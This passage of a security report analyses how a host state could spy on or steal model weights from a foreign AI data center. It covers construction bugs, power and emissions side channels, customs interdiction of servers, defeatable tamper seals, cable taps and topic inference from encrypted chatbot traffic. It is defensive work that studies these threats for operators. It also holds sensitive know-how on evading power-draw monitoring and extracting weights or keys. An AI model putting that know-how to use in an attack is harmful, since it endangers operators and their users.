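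Scale is a further problem, since SCIFs are usually far smaller than a hall full of servers. With four eight-chip servers to a rack, the example site's 10,000 servers would need 2,500 shielded racks, each with openings for coolant, power and data. The operator can shield fewer racks by keeping the weights in one part of the site and running less sensitive work elsewhere.

The most practical approach is probably to let local firms build the shell and to assume it is compromised. Inside it, a small foreign crew assembles a prefabricated enclosure, lays the data cables and closes the walls. The enclosure's security then depends much less on who built the shell. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that manufacturers' claims of compliance for prefabricated rooms may be wrong, so the operator should test the enclosure after assembly. Before signing any contract, the operator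 should also write a construction security plan, which costs very little compared with the building. *Concept to Clearance* (Society of American Military Engineers, 2026) lists what such a plan covers, including the neighbors, the workers, the control of drawings, and the purchase, shipping and storage of materials.

The construction route to conversations and anything visible on a screen is open in an ordinary building and narrowed by an inner enclosure. The route to the weights is also narrowed, because a device in the concrete would have to get a terabyte out of machines it does not touch. Cabling is easier to protect than concrete, because data cables are cheap and the operator's staff can lay them in open trays, where a later addition is visible. The cabling route is therefore narrowed, and encrypting the traffic between the racks would narrow it further.

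### Why a clean search proves little

An operator that inherits a finished building will want it searched, but each search method has gaps. A radio sweep finds only devices that are transmitting, so it misses any that are switched off or send their signal down a wire. X-rays work poorly on thick reinforced concrete. Another kind of detector sends out a radio signal and picks up the response from electronic components, even unpowered ones. Press accounts of the Moscow embassy described large numbers of ordinary diodes scattered through the concrete, which would set off such a detector almost everywhere. A working data center would do the same even without decoys, because it is full of electronics.

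Suppose the operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden device, and that a search would find one 60 percent of the time. If a search finds nothing, the chance of a device is still about 9 percent (0.08 divided by 0.88). A second search with the same equipment will lower that figure less than the first did, because it will tend to miss the same things.

Even help from the service that planted the devices may not establish that a building is free of them. In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, then head of the KGB, gave the American ambassador plans of the devices in the embassy in Moscow. The Americans could not confirm that the plans were complete, and they still rebuilt the upper floors. When a SCIF is extended into space that the government has not controlled, American rules call for that space to be stripped out as well as searched.

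Records from the construction period are more useful than a later search. An operator that photographed every wall and trench before it was closed up, and kept samples of the concrete, can compare what it finds later with what should be there. These records will not reveal a device that was already inside a part before the part reached the site.

### What power draw and emissions reveal

Once the site is running, its power draw and emissions can reveal what the machines are doing, utility maintenance gives outsiders access, and the supplier can cut the supply.

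The electricity company always knows roughly how much power the site uses, which reveals something about the work done there. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power problems of AI sites, training looks like a large, steady industrial load when measured hourly, while the load from answering users rises and falls with their requests.

A meter that takes readings more often could reveal more. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that measures a whole facility's power draw at least twice a second. Their method is meant to help outside inspectors enforce agreements on AI, but a host service could use it too. Over five-minute periods, it detected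 at least 96 percent of the training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

Only one of the eight strategies tested for hiding from this meter worked, and it relied on extreme variation in the amount of work per step. In small experiments, this strategy took 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well, and a full day of observation still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used it.

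These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has tested the method on a real site. The simulation gave one training run most of the site's power, so several large jobs at once might be harder to separate. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector. The operator has a cheaper defense than changing its training. The researchers note that equipment between the servers and the meter could remove the signal by suppressing the right frequency, and batteries that smooth the load over several seconds should have a similar effect.

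A utility could install a faster meter in its own substation without the operator noticing. From the readings, the host state's intelligence service would learn when a training run starts and ends, and therefore when a new model is ready to steal. Smoothing the site's power draw would make this timing harder to detect, but the total amount of power would stay visible. No published work suggests that anyone could read a model's weights from a site's electricity meter.

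Measurements closer to the chip reveal far more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200, a data-center AI chip. Five-second recordings let them distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including for models absent from their classifier's training data. The most successful method of disguising the workload reduced detection to between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a check for a characteristic dip in power raised it to at least 98 percent. They tested only one chip, and someone would need to get inside the server to attach the probe to the chip's cable.

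An operator could use this method to detect work on its chips that it did not schedule. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and trained a detector only on legitimate work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods that contained hidden training, and it caught training inserted between legitimate jobs after a median of 3 seconds. However, the baseline has to be clean. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely, with no warning that anything was wrong. An operator should therefore record its baseline before outsiders have had access to the machines.

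### Reading weights through the air

The chip's radio emissions are the most direct threat to the weights. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network with a probe held next to the exposed chip of a small Nvidia board. It needed hundreds of thousands of recordings, where earlier work had needed millions.

The team then tried a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, from 100 centimeters away and through glass. They made 2 million recordings while the card ran a language model with about a billion weights on known inputs. They targeted three weights and assumed that they already knew the seven neighbors of each, which left 5,106 possible values for each target. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

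This is evidence that the weights leak at a distance, but it is far from a theft. The example site's model would have about a trillion weights at one byte each, and its chips would sit among thousands of others giving off similar signals. Horvath and colleagues say the distant attack has limited practical use and that metal shielding would stop it. An attacker outside a Red Zone whose shielding has passed a test cannot steal the weights through emissions. From inside the room, this is harder but still possible, because a probe next to the chip gets a much stronger signal.

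Encryption keys are a more worrying target, since the attacker needs only a few bytes and researchers have extracted keys from many kinds of chips in this way since the 1990s. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and outside researchers find it hard to check because the designs are secret. An operator that can shield only some of its racks should therefore include the machines that handle keys, even if they never hold the weights. User data may leak too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructed users' text from the parts of a model that switched on as it processed each word.

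### Maintenance crews and control systems

The equipment that powers and cools a data center needs regular service, often from the company that sold it. Computers in the equipment open valves, switch power supplies and report faults. The American Security Project, in *Securing the Stack* (2026), points out that the controllers for power, cooling and fire suppression come from a small group of vendors whose supply chains are hard to trace.

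Hackers can get into utility systems remotely. According to the American Security Project, the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility. A host-state service would rarely need to hack in from a distance, because the local utility is within its reach.

An intruder can use a site's control systems to reach the machines that hold the weights. In 2013 criminals stole login details from a refrigeration contractor, used them to enter the network of the American retailer Target, and took data on about 40 million payment cards. Spies can also collect intelligence from the building systems themselves. Reuters reported in December 2020 that hackers had copied security-camera footage from the African Union headquarters and sent it out during working hours, when it blended in with normal network traffic.

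The safeguards are fairly simple. The operator should put the utility's meters and transformers at the edge of the grounds, so that utility crews never need to enter the building. Control systems should run on their own network, with no path to the servers. The American SCIF rules also require a list of every outside connection to the building's systems, its purpose and how it is protected. They allow remote maintenance only over a protected link from another secure room or a controlled area next door. That rule would cause trouble with many commercial contracts, because vendors often expect to monitor their equipment over the internet. These safeguards make it harder to steal the weights or tamper with the system by this route, but somebody still has to repair a failed pump beside the racks, and the operator may have nobody on site who can tell a proper repair from a bad one.

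### Cutting the supply

The host can also cut off the site's electricity or water. The American Security Project estimates that a medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons of cooling water a year, and that larger ones can use 5 million gallons a day. The operator will notice a cutoff immediately but may not learn why it happened. Grid companies have legitimate reasons to disconnect large customers during a shortage, and a government can easily present pressure on a company as a technical problem.

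A power cut can help someone steal from the site. It gives the utility a reason to send a crew, and staff who want to get customers back online may let that crew in with fewer checks than usual. Servers that lose power also lose the encryption keys in their memory, so someone has to supply the keys again when the servers restart. The operator should decide before the first outage that it will release keys only from abroad and only after the normal checks, however long the delay.

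On-site generation makes the operator less dependent on the grid, but the host still controls much of what the power plant needs. Generating 100 megawatts from diesel takes about 600,000 liters a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks on the host's roads. Gas turbines require less fuel handling but usually depend on a pipeline that the host or one of its companies controls. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying 100 megawatts around the clock would take about 8 square kilometers of them in a sunny country, plus batteries for the night.

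Generating power on site improves secrecy only modestly. A site that makes all its own power has no electricity meter for the utility to read, and fewer utility workers have a reason to visit. But nearly all the power still turns into heat, so a thermal camera or the cooling-water bill would show roughly how much computing is going on. The generators also come with their own maintenance firms and remote monitoring.

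A site that depends on the grid and has only a few hours of backup fuel is vulnerable if the host state cuts off its supplies. Storing several days' worth of fuel and water reduces this risk by giving the operator time to finish or save its work, move customers to another site and, if relations have broken down, erase the model weights before the power runs out.

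## Shipping the hardware through customs

An operator that flies in its own crew and enclosure still has to bring its servers across the host's border. A server for the example site might leave a factory in Taiwan or Mexico, stop at a plant where an integrator mounts it in a rack, and then travel by cargo plane and truck. Interdiction means diverting goods in transit to inspect or alter them before delivery. Any state along the way could try it, but the host state has the best opportunity because its customs officers can keep a crate for days with nobody from the operator present.

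| Stage | Who has the crate | Can the host state hold it lawfully and alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and rack assembly abroad | Manufacturer, then integrator | No, but the country of manufacture can |
| Flight and transfers | Freight company, airport handlers | No, but transit countries can |
| Unloading at the host's airport | Ground handlers, often a state-linked firm | Usually |
| Customs clearance and storage | Customs | Yes, with a legal right to open it |
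| Road to the site | Trucking company | Briefly, for example at a police stop |
| Loading dock and storeroom | The operator, if it controls them | No, unless a local guard or landlord has the keys |
| Spare parts and replacements | Everyone above, again | Yes, at every delivery |

Customs law gives importers some protection. Under the European Union's customs code, which applies in Germany, the importer has a right to be present or represented when officers examine the goods. Under the Revised Kyoto Convention, an international agreement on customs procedure, member countries are to grant requests to attend except in exceptional circumstances. Neither rule helps if customs never announces the examination. The operator should still always ask to attend, because a refusal, or a delay to only some of the crates, gives it a reason to inspect those crates more closely.

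### The typewriters in Moscow

The best-documented case of a host state altering foreign equipment comes from the US embassy in Moscow. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces the discovery to 1983, when the NSA learned that an allied government had found a sophisticated Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a secret plan to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and bring the old machines back to Maryland for examination.

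On July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM typewriter. He X-rayed the machine and found circuits hidden inside a metal bar that ran along its length. Searchers found 16 altered typewriters, 13 in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. Sensors in the bar picked up the movements of the arms that positioned the typing ball, and a transmitter sent the data to a listening post in short radio bursts. The embassy's cipher machines gave no protection because the implant recorded each document as a secretary typed it, before it was encrypted.

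The first altered typewriter had arrived in October 1976, so the operation ran for about eight years. The implants transmitted in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, and their operators could switch them off by remote control when American inspectors visited. The Americans missed a chance to find them in 1978, when a technician examined typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and the parts around the power switch. He assumed that any implant would draw on the machine's electricity, but the implants of that time ran on batteries. Nobody could establish what the Soviets had learned, because the embassy routinely destroyed its records every two years and could not say where the 16 machines had stood.

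Nobody saw the bugs being installed. Maneki reasonably infers that Soviet intelligence most likely did the work while customs officials had the typewriters. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine. Manufacturers design modern servers to open in minutes, and half an hour's work would go unnoticed in an ordinary customs delay. An operator therefore cannot treat quick clearance as a sign that nobody touched the crate.

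### Routers, trackers and a disputed story

The United States has altered equipment bound for other countries. An internal NSA article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), describes staff diverting shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, installing implants, then repackaging the equipment and sending it on. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the article, and journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. According to Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices*, Greenwald also said the agency resealed the boxes with a factory seal.

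One of the altered devices went to Syria's state telecom company. It made no contact with the NSA for several months, so a check of its network traffic during the first weeks would have found nothing. When it did, it gave the agency access to the billing records of a mobile network. The agency had not known that the network used the same equipment. The article ranks such operations among the most productive of the NSA unit that ran them.

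In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips to catch illegal diversion to China. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), which carried the story, attributes it to two people with direct knowledge. The authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. According to heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*, some trackers were on or in the packaging and others were inside the servers. It is not publicly known which agency placed them or at what point in the journey. Fortune (2025) notes that American law enforcement has used trackers on other goods for decades.

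A tracker reveals a server's location, not its data. But hiding one inside a server takes the same short, unsupervised access as hiding a more harmful device. The practice also makes it harder to identify who planted a device, because an operator that finds an unfamiliar part in a new server cannot tell from the part alone whether the host state, a transit country or its own government put it there.

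The most famous story about altered servers remains in dispute. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it in detail. British and American security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly shown an altered board. Fortune (2016) had earlier relayed one unnamed source's claim that Apple suspected third parties of adding chips to its servers during shipping, which is also thin evidence. An operator can leave both stories out of its planning, since the typewriters and the NSA's own article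 already show that intelligence services alter hardware.

### Sealed and accompanied transport

The NSA took several measures to detect tampering with the roughly 10 tons of replacement equipment it shipped to the Moscow embassy. Staff sealed the equipment in plastic bags that Soviet technicians could not have reproduced, and coated some components with a material that would show any interference. The staples and strap seals on the crates had microscopic markings, and light sensors in the trailers recorded the date whenever someone opened a door. Two couriers with security clearances flew with the shipment to Germany, where Americans guarded it until it went on to Moscow in stages. To the NSA's knowledge, nobody interfered with it. The Soviets switched off the embassy elevator after the first day, so staff had to carry most of the equipment up the stairs.

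The NSA's most important packing material was burlap, one of the cheapest, because it marked the crates as diplomatic cargo that Soviet customs could not inspect. A company has no such exemption. Its couriers can accompany a crate on the plane and truck, but they must wait outside the customs warehouse if an officer tells them to. They can confirm that nobody touched the crate before it entered or after it left, and they can give the operator an exact record of when it was inside.

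Even a large site can afford to send couriers with its hardware. At roughly a tonne per crated rack, the example site's 2,500 racks would weigh 250 times as much as the Moscow shipment and fill about 20 large cargo planes. Two couriers on each plane would cost almost nothing compared with the servers. The operator should put more effort into its agreement with the host. Before it signs for land, it should ask that customs clear the racks at the site, with the operator's staff present.

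### How seals fail

Seals are supposed to reveal, but not prevent, tampering when nobody from the operator is watching the hardware. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent 15 years trying to open and reclose seals without detection. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reports that the team defeated all 244 seals it studied in detail, including some used in nuclear applications. The fastest attack on each seal took one practiced person with simple tools an average of 1.4 minutes, with a median of 43 seconds.

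The prices of the seals varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the average time needed to defeat a seal. The abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002), an earlier study by the same group, also reports that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones.

The evidence that the seals were "defeated" is uneven. The team ran rigorous blind tests, with the people who used or inspected the seals, for only 7 percent of its 393 attacks. For about a third, no user was available and the team relied on its own judgment. Some of those attacks might fail against an alert inspector. Still, the team used cheap tools, and a state service would have better ones.

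Tamper-evident packaging did no better. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, report opening and reclosing shrink film, adhesive labels, holograms and police evidence bags without leaving obvious traces. Undergraduate students typically did the work.

Better procedures restore much of the lost protection. About 60 percent of the attacks had a simple and cheap countermeasure, usually a change in how people install or inspect the seal, and another 27 percent had a harder but feasible one. Inspectors have to know how someone would attack the particular seal they are checking, and they need practice on samples that have already been opened. An operator gets very little protection from good seals if it leaves the checking to whoever is at the loading dock.

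Johnston and colleagues also built "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret that tampering destroys. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until someone looks, which gives an intruder time to repair the seal or replace it with a copy. One anti-evidence prototype, built from $8 of parts, sits inside the crate and computes a new two-letter code every minute from the time and a secret key. When a sensor detects light, the seal erases the key and permanently displays the current time and code. An inspector who opens the crate at 3:10 should see 3:10 and the right code. An intruder who opened it the night before cannot work out the code for 3:10 and has one chance in 169 of guessing it.

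The researchers described these seals as prototypes. Such a seal depends on its sensor, and a dead battery looks the same as an intrusion. But a service that had to open ten crates would almost certainly guess wrong on most of them. The seals are useful for detecting openings that nobody announced, but customs officers may lawfully open a crate. In that case, even a perfect seal only confirms an opening the operator already knew about, and it doesn't show what happened while the crate was open.

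### Imaging and weighing

After an announced opening, the operator has to look inside the server. Weighing it is quick, but an eight-chip AI server weighs about 130 kilograms, and an implant of a few grams could be hidden by the normal weight variation between two servers of the same model. Weighing each circuit board separately reduces that variation, but a service could still replace a part with one of equal weight.

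X-rays show much more if inspectors know what the server should look like. In 1984 the NSA X-rayed and took apart every item before it went to Moscow, and kept the results for comparison when the equipment came back. The agency had already found that manufacturers' diagrams often did not match the machines they delivered. When an X-ray showed additional circuits in the first altered typewriter, NSA engineers argued the next morning about whether the circuits were an implant, because some models had a memory that could explain them. Server makers also substitute parts during a production run, so an X-ray of one sample server is a weak reference for the rest. The best reference is an X-ray of the same server taken before it left the factory.

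The NSA's technicians checked the cipher machines first because they expected to find the implant there. An operator could make a similar mistake by inspecting only its AI servers. The NSA's 2010 article was about network devices, and power supplies and cables pass through the same customs warehouse with less scrutiny.

### Apple's checks on its own servers

Apple has published the most detailed account of how a company can protect AI servers between the factory and the data center. Its Private Cloud Compute service answers AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's phone. Apple builds servers for the service in Houston and announced in October 2025 that they had begun shipping to its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware.

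According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, staff record the components of every server and photograph them in high resolution before sealing it and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several teams check it again and compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. The server gets a certificate for its encryption keys only after this check, and customers' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid one. A host service that altered a server would therefore have to fool both the inspectors and the people who issue the certificates.

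EY (2026) concluded that these controls worked effectively in the year to April 2026. A server must pass five checks, and no employee can approve it alone. But Apple keeps some servers in buildings run by other companies, and the audit did not examine physical security there. For an operator on foreign soil, physical security in those buildings is the part of the arrangement most likely to fail. Apple has published such reports about every three months since July 2025, which at least makes it harder for the checks to lapse unnoticed.

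Apple also limits what a single altered server could reveal. A customer's device encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and the system that picks the group does not know who the customer is. An intelligence service that altered a few servers would therefore get a random sample of requests and could not target a particular diplomat's. Spreading requests across servers limits the exposure of user data, but it does not protect model weights, since one server may hold a complete copy.

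In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it does not build the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the hardware involved. Apple can add entries to it, but nobody can quietly delete them. For the most sensitive components, security chips from at least two independent vendors must prove what software is running, so corrupting one vendor's chip is not enough to fake the proof.

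Most AI operators are in a weaker position than Apple, which designs its own servers, processors and operating system. An operator that buys Nvidia systems depends on the manufacturer or integrator for reference pictures. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have little leverage because so few companies make the key AI hardware, and that they must trust the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) in network cards and switches as well as in the AI chips. But a buyer ordering 10,000 servers, worth roughly $3 billion, can probably insist on placing its own inspectors at the integrator's plant.

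### How many servers to inspect

X-raying 10,000 servers and comparing the pictures takes a long time, so the operator will probably inspect only some of them after customs. Suppose the service has altered 10. If the operator inspects a random 5 percent of the servers, the chance of missing all 10 is about 0.95^10, or 60 percent, so the inspection finds at least one about 40 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the operator has to inspect about 26 percent of the servers.

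These figures assume that inspectors recognize an implant whenever they look at one. If they recognize it only half the time, inspecting 5 percent of the servers gives them about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one. With *k* altered servers, a fraction *f* inspected and a chance *r* of recognizing an implant, the chance of finding at least one is roughly 1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)^*k*.

| Servers inspected | 10 altered, always recognized | 10 altered, recognized half the time | 1 altered, always recognized | 1 altered, recognized half the time |
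|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 40% | 22% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2,600 (26%) | 95% | 75% | 26% | 13% |
| 5,200 (52%) | Over 99.9% | 95% | 52% | 26% |

The columns for imperfect inspection overstate the chance of finding an implant, because inspectors who miss one will tend to miss the others too. The technician in Moscow in 1978 would have missed the implant in every typewriter he examined. If there is a 50 percent chance that the operator's method cannot detect this type of implant, the chance of finding one cannot exceed 50 percent, even if the staff inspect every server. Beyond a certain sample size, the operator gains more by taking a few servers completely apart than by X-raying another thousand.

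The right half of the table is more worrying, because a service that wants the weights may need to alter only one server. The operator can make this harder by choosing at random, after delivery, which servers will handle the weights. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 do, a service that alters one server has a 10 percent chance of reaching the weights, and it must alter 22 to raise that chance to 90 percent. Inspecting 5 percent of the servers would then find at least one altered server 68 percent of the time, or 43 percent if the inspectors recognize only half the implants. The random choice requires little more than some recabling, and it raises the chance of detection more than doubling the number of inspections would.

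In the earlier example of a host with a $30 billion investment at risk, a chance of detection above about 3 percent was enough to deter theft. If the host alters one server and inspectors recognize half the implants they examine, the operator can reach that chance by checking 7 percent of the servers. If exposure would cost the host only $3 billion, the operator would have to check two-thirds of them.

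Inspecting a 26 percent sample is manageable, since at two hours per server it takes 5,200 hours, or about a month for 30 people. After the shipment has cleared customs, the inspectors should pick the servers with random numbers generated abroad and inspect them inside the operator's own enclosure. They should also inspect every crate that customs opened or held unusually long. If they confirm even one implant, they should inspect all the remaining servers.

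### What attestation can and cannot prove

The operator can check the firmware on all 10,000 servers remotely, using a process called attestation. When a chip that supports attestation starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of firmware before running it, then signs the list of fingerprints with a key stored in its hardware. Someone in another country can compare the signed list with the fingerprints of the approved versions. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to prove their identity and firmware this way before anyone sends them sensitive data, and to check one another before exchanging any. The operator can also withhold the key to the model weights until the fingerprints match.

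Attestation is strong evidence that the chip is genuine and has started with approved firmware. If a host service replaced the firmware in the customs warehouse, the fingerprint would be wrong, and a fake chip would not produce a valid signature. Under the draft SL5 standard, the operator also tests a sample of chips before accepting the delivery, to confirm that they reject unsigned code and keep the rest of the server out of their memory. None of these checks protects against someone who altered the chip's design during manufacturing. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such an attacker could bypass every other protection.

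The chip's signed statement also proves nothing about parts that the chip does not measure. The fingerprints cover code that the chip loads. A small listening circuit attached to a data line on the circuit board neither adds to nor changes that code, so every fingerprint still matches. The chip's statement about itself is accurate, and the altered server passes. The implants in the Moscow typewriters worked similarly, sensing the moving parts while the machines went on typing correctly.

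An operator is more likely to notice an implant that does more than read data. One that poses as a network card may appear in the server's hardware inventory, and one that changes data on a protected link causes errors. The intelligence service therefore has good reason to keep its implant passive, but a passive implant can read only the unencrypted data that crosses the board. The draft SL5 standard calls for chips that encrypt all data leaving them, though according to the draft, today's commercial chips do not yet meet all its requirements. Buying a server with fewer unencrypted links therefore protects against implants added at customs that inspections miss.

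A passive implant still has to get its recording out. A shielded rack blocks radio signals. If the implant uses the server's network connection, the operator can limit and examine the traffic, and sending a terabyte through a narrow channel would take months. The implant could also store the recording until a repair worker takes the part away. A one-terabyte memory card is about the size of a fingernail, so the operator should destroy faulty parts from sensitive servers on site instead of returning them to the vendor.

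Together, these safeguards make it harder for a host state to use customs access to steal the weights or compromise the system's integrity, since attestation catches altered firmware. Encryption keys are more exposed, because a key that crosses the board unencrypted can still be stolen this way and is small enough to be sent out unnoticed.

### Spare parts

Replacement parts give customs new opportunities for as long as the site runs. The example site has 80,000 AI chips, and if 3 percent of them fail each year, it needs more than six replacements a day. A replacement is easier to target than the original delivery because the host knows which site ordered it, the order may reveal which machine it will go into, and the staff want it installed quickly.

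Buying a large stock of spares at the start avoids most of this. Two years' worth of chips, at perhaps $30,000 each, would cost about $140 million, less than 5 percent of the cost of the servers. The spares can travel with the first accompanied shipments and go through the same inspection. The operator keeps them in its own locked store and draws them at random, so nobody can predict which part will go into which server.

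The operator can hide the destination of parts it did not stock. After photographs of NSA staff opening a Cisco box became public, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later began shipping equipment to fake addresses (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). An operator can do something similar by having a reseller in another country buy parts from general stock and forward them through an office unconnected with the data center. The American rule that staff should pick building materials at random for secure rooms abroad follows the same logic. This works for a box of network cards but not for whole racks, because in most host countries only a few buildings could have ordered them.

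Disguised buying also creates a legal risk. The customs declaration must name the goods and the importer truthfully, and a false one gives the host a lawful reason to seize the shipment. The operator should therefore end the disguise at the border, file an accurate declaration in the name of a real local company, and have a member of its staff waiting to collect the box.

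## Connecting the site over the host's cables and carriers

Once the servers have passed inspection, the operator has to connect them to the outside world, mostly over lines and equipment owned by companies that the host state licenses. Traffic leaves the building as light in a glass fiber, which runs through a duct under the street to a carrier's building. Equipment there merges the site's traffic with that of other customers. Traffic bound for another company's network may pass to that network at an exchange point, a hall where many networks connect to shared switches. Traffic for other continents usually continues to an undersea cable's landing station.

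| Point on the path | Who usually controls it | What a tap there collects | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duct and manholes near the site | Carrier or city | The site's traffic and little else | Signal strength, if it runs its own equipment on the fiber |
| Carrier's building | Carrier | All of the site's traffic on that carrier | Almost nothing |
| Exchange point | Private company or association | Traffic passing between many networks | Nothing, but private links can avoid it |
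| Landing station | Cable owners, often with the national carrier | International traffic on that cable | Nothing, but it can choose among cables |

At any of these places, someone can copy traffic with an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light into a second fiber. Carriers routinely use splitters for testing. One that takes 10 percent of the light weakens the signal by about 0.46 decibels, roughly as much as a mediocre connector does. An operator that leases an unlit fiber and runs its own equipment at both ends can log the signal strength and investigate sudden drops, but it will not notice a splitter that was there when logging began. On an ordinary leased line, the operator cannot measure the light in the carrier's fiber, because the carrier's equipment regenerates the signal along the way.

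### Tempora and the Danish cables

In June 2013 The Guardian reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had attached probes to transatlantic cables where they land in Britain. The program, called Tempora, had been running for about 18 months. GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fiber links and could process traffic from at least 46 of them at a time. At 10 gigabits per second each, 200 links can carry about 21 petabytes a day. The agency kept content for three days and metadata for 30. The cable companies had to cooperate and could not reveal the warrants that compelled them.

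The British government has never confirmed or denied Tempora, though it defended the program's legal regime in court. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the regime had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body authorized the warrants. The court did not rule out bulk interception itself.

GCHQ built Tempora to sift the traffic of millions of people, and watching one data center is a much smaller job. A 100-gigabit line out of the example site carries less than a quarter of what GCHQ could process more than a decade ago. Tempora's three-day storage limit applied to bulk collection, and a service can keep selected traffic far longer. US rules that The Guardian published the same month let the NSA keep encrypted communications for as long as they are useful for codebreaking.

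A host can also give an ally access to its cable traffic. In May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR, working with other European news organizations, reported that the NSA had used its cooperation with Denmark's military intelligence service to spy on politicians in Germany, France, Sweden and Norway, including Angela Merkel. DR's unnamed sources described an internal Danish investigation of NSA searches of Danish cable traffic between 2012 and 2014. DR had earlier reported that the NSA also searched for information on Danish and other European defense companies while Denmark was choosing a new fighter aircraft. In December 2021 a government-appointed commission found no grounds to criticize the Danish service, but its full report is secret. If DR's account is right, a host that opens its cables to a partner may not control what the partner searches for, and the operator has to consider both services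 even when the host has no interest in the operator's models.

Germany's intelligence service, the BND, can legally order an internet exchange to hand over copies of traffic. DE-CIX, which operates the exchange in Frankfurt, sued over these orders and lost in 2018. A pending intelligence reform would let the BND store such traffic for months.

### What a listener gets from encrypted traffic

Any competent operator encrypts everything that leaves the building, so a tap collects only ciphertext and its timing, volume and endpoint addresses. A listener who can also divert the connection or obtain a false certificate may be able to go beyond passive collection.

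IP addresses reveal the most about users. A carrier in the host country knows which subscriber holds which address, so it can list the residents who use the site's chatbot, and how often they use it, without decrypting anything. Traffic volume reveals more about the operator. When a terabyte arrives from headquarters overnight, an eavesdropper can guess that a new model has been loaded onto the machines. The transfer is better evidence of this than any electricity meter reading.

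The operator can hide the volume and timing of traffic between two of its own sites by having its encryption devices fill idle capacity with encrypted filler, so that the line always looks equally busy. This costs little once the line is leased. It doesn't work for connections from the public, which start and stop as people use the service, so the host's intelligence service can still observe the timing and endpoints of those connections.

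### Guessing the topic of a conversation

Encrypted traffic from chatbots reveals more than traffic from most websites because chatbots send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and the size of each packet reflects the length of the words inside. In March 2024 a team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used this pattern to reconstruct 29 percent of AI assistants' responses accurately and to infer the topic of 55 percent. Some providers responded by padding the packets.

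In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) inferred conversation topics from packet sizes and timing together. They trained a classifier to separate questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. In tests on 28 popular language models, the classifier often exceeded 98 percent on a score that rewards both finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms.

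For surveillance, a classifier's false alarms matter more than its overall score. Suppose the host's carriers see a million conversations a day with the site's chatbot, and 100 of them concern a topic that interests the service. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or tested their classifier at the same ratio of 10,000 to 1. For many models, it found 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. In the example, the service would identify 5 to 20 people a day without investigating anyone else by mistake.

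These figures come from a laboratory, and real mobile networks distort timing. A service would also have to train a classifier for each topic and each model, but it can gather the training data by opening an ordinary account and asking questions.

McDonald and Bar Or evaluated three fixes: random padding, sending several words at once, and injecting dummy packets. Each weakened the attack without stopping it. Microsoft said at publication that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and its own cloud service had adopted protections. OpenAI's protection adds random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. Microsoft judged that its own version weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk.

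An operator on foreign soil could use a cruder fix, sending every answer at a fixed pace and padding it to 64 kilobytes. For a million conversations a day, this would add only about 6 megabits per second of traffic. The main drawback is delay, since users would wait for words that the model had already written. The carrier would still know who was talking to the chatbot, but it would have more difficulty inferring the topics. How much more depends on how much delay the operator accepts.

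### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

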